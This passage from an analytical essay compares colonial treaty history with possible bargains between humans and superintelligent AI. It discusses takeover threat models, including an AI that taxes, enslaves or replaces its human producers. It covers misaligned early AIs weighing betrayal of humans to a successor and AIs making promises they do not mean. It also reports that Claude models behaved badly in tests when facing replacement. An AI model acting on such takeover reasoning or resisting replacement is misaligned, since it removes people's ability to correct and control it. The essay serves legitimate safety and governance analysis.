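In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI never pays for zinc, but if it is patient, it leaves people enough zinc that they choose to stay.

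In the third setting, the AI has no rivals, so humans have nowhere else to go. But they will produce less in future if the AI takes everything now, so a patient AI taxes them instead. Suppose it could seize zinc worth 100 this year and 20 in each later year, or collect 60 in tax every year. Taxing is better for the AI if it values next year's zinc more than half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

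In the last setting, the AI has only one chance to deal with humans, so it gains nothing from protecting their future production. Humans respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves hardly anything to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's study of traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. An AI that won't wait for delivery ignores the humans.

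Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans cannot impose credible punishments, they cannot leave, and the AI is shortsighted. But his standard for avoiding the worst is low, since he says the third setting also covers enslavement, in which the AI would feed and educate people if this raised their output.

His model fits some of the treaty record. Athens demanded tribute from its allies, and Britain wanted money and loyalty from the Indian princes, so both had a reason to leave the weaker side able to pay. The model fits settler colonies much less well, because the stronger party there mainly wanted land and could bring its own people to work it.

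Thompson's AI can choose how much zinc to take, but it can't replace the people who produce it. Adding that option can reverse his conclusion about patience. Suppose the AI could either take 60 a year from humans forever, or spend five years building its own mines, with no income, and then get 100 a year. If it values next year at 0.8 of this year, taking from humans is worth 300 to it and replacing them about 164. If it values next year at 0.95 of this year, taking from humans is worth 1,200 and replacing them about 1,550, so in this example the more patient AI replaces its human producers.

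Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that harms humans by accident, for instance through pollution, and suggests that humans might pay it to stop. But an AI that needs nothing from humans may not want anything they could offer as payment.

### Ants and the balance of power

Some people doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans, because humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, answered this argument in her 2023 essay *We Don't Trade with Ants*. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning places too small for people to reach. Grace argues that the main reason people don't hire ants is that they can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to humans.

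Grace is right that the comparison with ants is misleading on this point. But while being able to communicate makes an agreement possible, whether the stronger party keeps it depends on other things. Americans could talk to the Cherokees, and the Cherokees still lost their land.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about cooperation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that humans cooperate partly because power among them is fairly balanced, and that this reason would disappear if an AI became far more powerful than humans.

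The treaty record mostly supports them. Weaker parties usually did better while they could still fight or turn to a rival power. In the exceptions, such as the Åland Islands, the stronger party lost little by keeping its word. None of these cases shows what happens at the extreme that worries Bengio, because even the strongest empire had to think about rebellions, rivals and the cost of its army.

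### Sharing a legal system

AIs might also differ from colonial powers by developing within the legal system of the people they deal with. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that AIs with legal rights would have a peaceful way to pursue their goals, and so less reason to rebel. If AIs also relied on the same courts and property rules as humans for dealing with each other, they might hesitate to rob humans, since this would weaken rules that protected them too.

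Salib and Goldstein point to a partial precedent. American courts enforce the contracts of foreigners and foreign companies even though they can't vote, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that their contract rights become worthless. If governments did, that trade would stop.

Colonial history is less reassuring about shared law. The Treaty of Waitangi gave Māori the rights of British subjects, yet they lost much of their land through lawful proceedings in the Native Land Court. Settlers could take Māori property without abandoning property rights because they changed how the rules applied to Māori and kept their own titles secure.

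AIs that came to dominate lawmaking could do the same to humans. Shared law would protect humans better if the AIs could not easily write one rule for humans and another for themselves. Writing separate rules might be hard if AIs differed greatly from one another and each feared being singled out next. It would probably be much easier if most of them were copies of one model.

Law also helped Native nations and Māori long after the original breaches, because judges and voters in the stronger society eventually sympathized with them. Humans might find no sympathizers among AIs, and no court would be left if an AI destroyed human institutions. But developers train AIs on human writing, including arguments for keeping promises to the weak. Nobody knows whether that training would leave a superintelligence with anything like sympathy. The treaty record gives no reason to count on it, since colonists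 could read the same arguments and still broke their treaties.

### Writing the terms and shaping the partner

Humans will write the first agreements with AIs while humans are still the stronger side, so they can ask the AI to do its part first. For example, if an AI reveals a security flaw before anyone pays it, it can't take that information back when it grows stronger.

Writing the terms helps humans much less with promises that the AI must keep later. The Ottoman sultans wrote their own grants to European merchants, but this did not protect their successors once the balance of power had reversed. Even a perfectly drafted promise from an AI would need something to enforce it after humans became weaker.

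Humans can also try to shape an AI's goals. Earlier powers could shape their treaty partners' goals only crudely. Rome brought up some foreign princes as hostages, and one, Juba II, later ruled Mauretania as a loyal ally. Another, Vonones, became king of Parthia, but many Parthians despised his Roman habits and a rival drove him out. An AI developer has far more control over its model's training than Rome had over a hostage's upbringing.

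The ability to train the other party is potentially the greatest advantage humans have over the weaker parties in the treaty record. If training reliably made an AI care about people, humans would not need to rely on punishment or payment. But an agreement is most useful when training has gone wrong. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, even successfully training an AI to keep deals might produce a strange preference that a superintelligence could satisfy without helping anyone.

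The power to shape an AI's values also gives the AI a reason to distrust humans. A company could promise to respect a model's wishes and then train the model to want something that costs less to provide. Treaty partners of the United States did not have to worry that Congress would change what they wanted in this way.

### Promises between generations

Nineteenth-century treaties between governments usually remained in force after the people who signed them died. It is less clear who would be bound by an AI's promise. *If Anyone Builds It* advises treating a weak AI and the superintelligence that grows out of it as different people. Most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four, and the superintelligence might not consider itself bound by the weak AI's promises either.

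The older Ottoman capitulations dealt with this problem by requiring each new sultan to confirm them. Humans could ask each new model to confirm earlier agreements, but a model capable enough to overpower humans could refuse, or agree without meaning it. The check would have to come before the model became that capable.

The break between generations also gives humans a chance to bargain. A misaligned AI that is too weak to take over might hope that its successor will do so and reward it. Redwood Research thinks this is often a poor bet, because the successor may want something different and cannot negotiate before it exists. Humans can already negotiate with the early AI, and could offer it a better deal in return for help against later ones.

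This makes the early AI rather like a weak ally in wartime, and such allies often do badly once the danger has passed. The Delawares, for example, never got the state that American commissioners had suggested to them in 1778. Redwood Research compares the early AI to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope of a reward from the conquerors. Humans, as the city's defenders, might find it easier than real defenders to buy loyalty, because they would need to pay only one AI or a few, whereas a city may contain too many possible traitors to pay.

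All of this could happen quickly. Māori went from a large majority to a minority in less than twenty years, which was fast compared with other peoples who signed treaties. In the scenario that opens Redwood Research's post, an AI that might have made a deal arrives only nine months before the one that takes over is deployed.

Fast change mostly hurts humans. Courts did more than any other safeguard to repair old breaches, but they usually took more than a century. Reputation and mutual trust also take time to build. Speed does help with very short agreements, because an AI may have to keep its promise for only a few months before humans can verify the result and pay the AI. For these agreements, a strong party's record over the first year or two of a treaty is more relevant than its record over fifty years.

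### Promises made to AIs

Until the balance of power changes, AIs are the weaker party. They cannot own property or sue, and the companies that made them can retrain or delete them. Redwood Research lists humanity's history of broken promises among the reasons an AI might refuse a deal, along with researchers' practice of giving AIs false information. An AI also risks more than the company by negotiating, because if it admits to being misaligned, by default only the company will remember the conversation.

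In November 2025 Anthropic made two promises about the Claude models it retires. It would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. It would also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included the models' possible welfare and a concern about safety, because Claude models in some tests had behaved badly when they faced replacement.

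In January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 but kept it available to paying users. In its interview, the model had expressed interest in continuing to share its writing, so the company set up a newsletter for its essays. Anthropic also repeated its promise to preserve weights, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement, in the constitution it published for Claude that January.

These promises to preserve models resemble the yearly cloth for the Six Nations. Storing a model is cheap for a large AI company, so keeping the promise for a year or two is weak evidence that the company would keep a promise that cost much more. No outside body can enforce the promise on the model's behalf. It would also end if the company did, much as the Indian princes' treaties ended when Britain left. Still, cheap promises can be worth making. The cloth has kept a treaty in effect for more than two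 centuries, and a preserved model could benefit from a better promise later.

Greenblatt and Fish's 2025 test on Claude 3 Opus went a little further, because they offered money and paid it. This adds one small promise to those humans have kept to an AI. It is very little evidence of what would happen if the amount were a billion dollars, or if the AI's disclosure had embarrassed the company.

Claude's frequent acceptance of the offer does not show that it believed the promise, just as a Native nation's signature on a treaty did not show that it trusted the United States. Claude faced a milder choice than those nations did, but it could not leave, and its training had shaped how it responded to people who offered it deals.

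Redwood Research proposes a stronger arrangement: a company would pay into a foundation whose trustees had a duty to represent the AI. The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. The foundation could invest the money until people had better tools to tell whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement, then spend it on the AI's behalf, as long as this did no harm.

A foundation would give the AI someone who could go to court for it, which treaty peoples often lacked. But trustees can fail too. American law has long treated the federal government as a trustee for Native nations, yet in 2009 the government agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit over its mismanagement of land and money it held for individual Native people. Redwood Research would choose trustees who cared about their mission and look for a country whose courts would hold them to it.

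Some people also make promises to AIs that they never intend to keep. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if they offered it $2,000, and some treated such offers as an ordinary prompting technique. *If Anyone Builds It* condemns the practice, although its authors doubt that ChatGPT is conscious and expect a superintelligence to break its own promises. They think people should deal fairly with anything they can bargain with. People also have a practical reason to deal fairly, because developers train later models on text that describes how people treated earlier ones.

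Late payment might do an AI less harm than it did to treaty peoples. By the time a court awards money for a promise broken in 1850, everyone who signed is dead. A company can store a model for decades and then run it again, so the same AI that kept the agreement could receive what it was owed. This would be worth little to an AI that cared only about the near future, and its worth to a more patient one would depend largely on whether anyone still had the weights, the records and the money.
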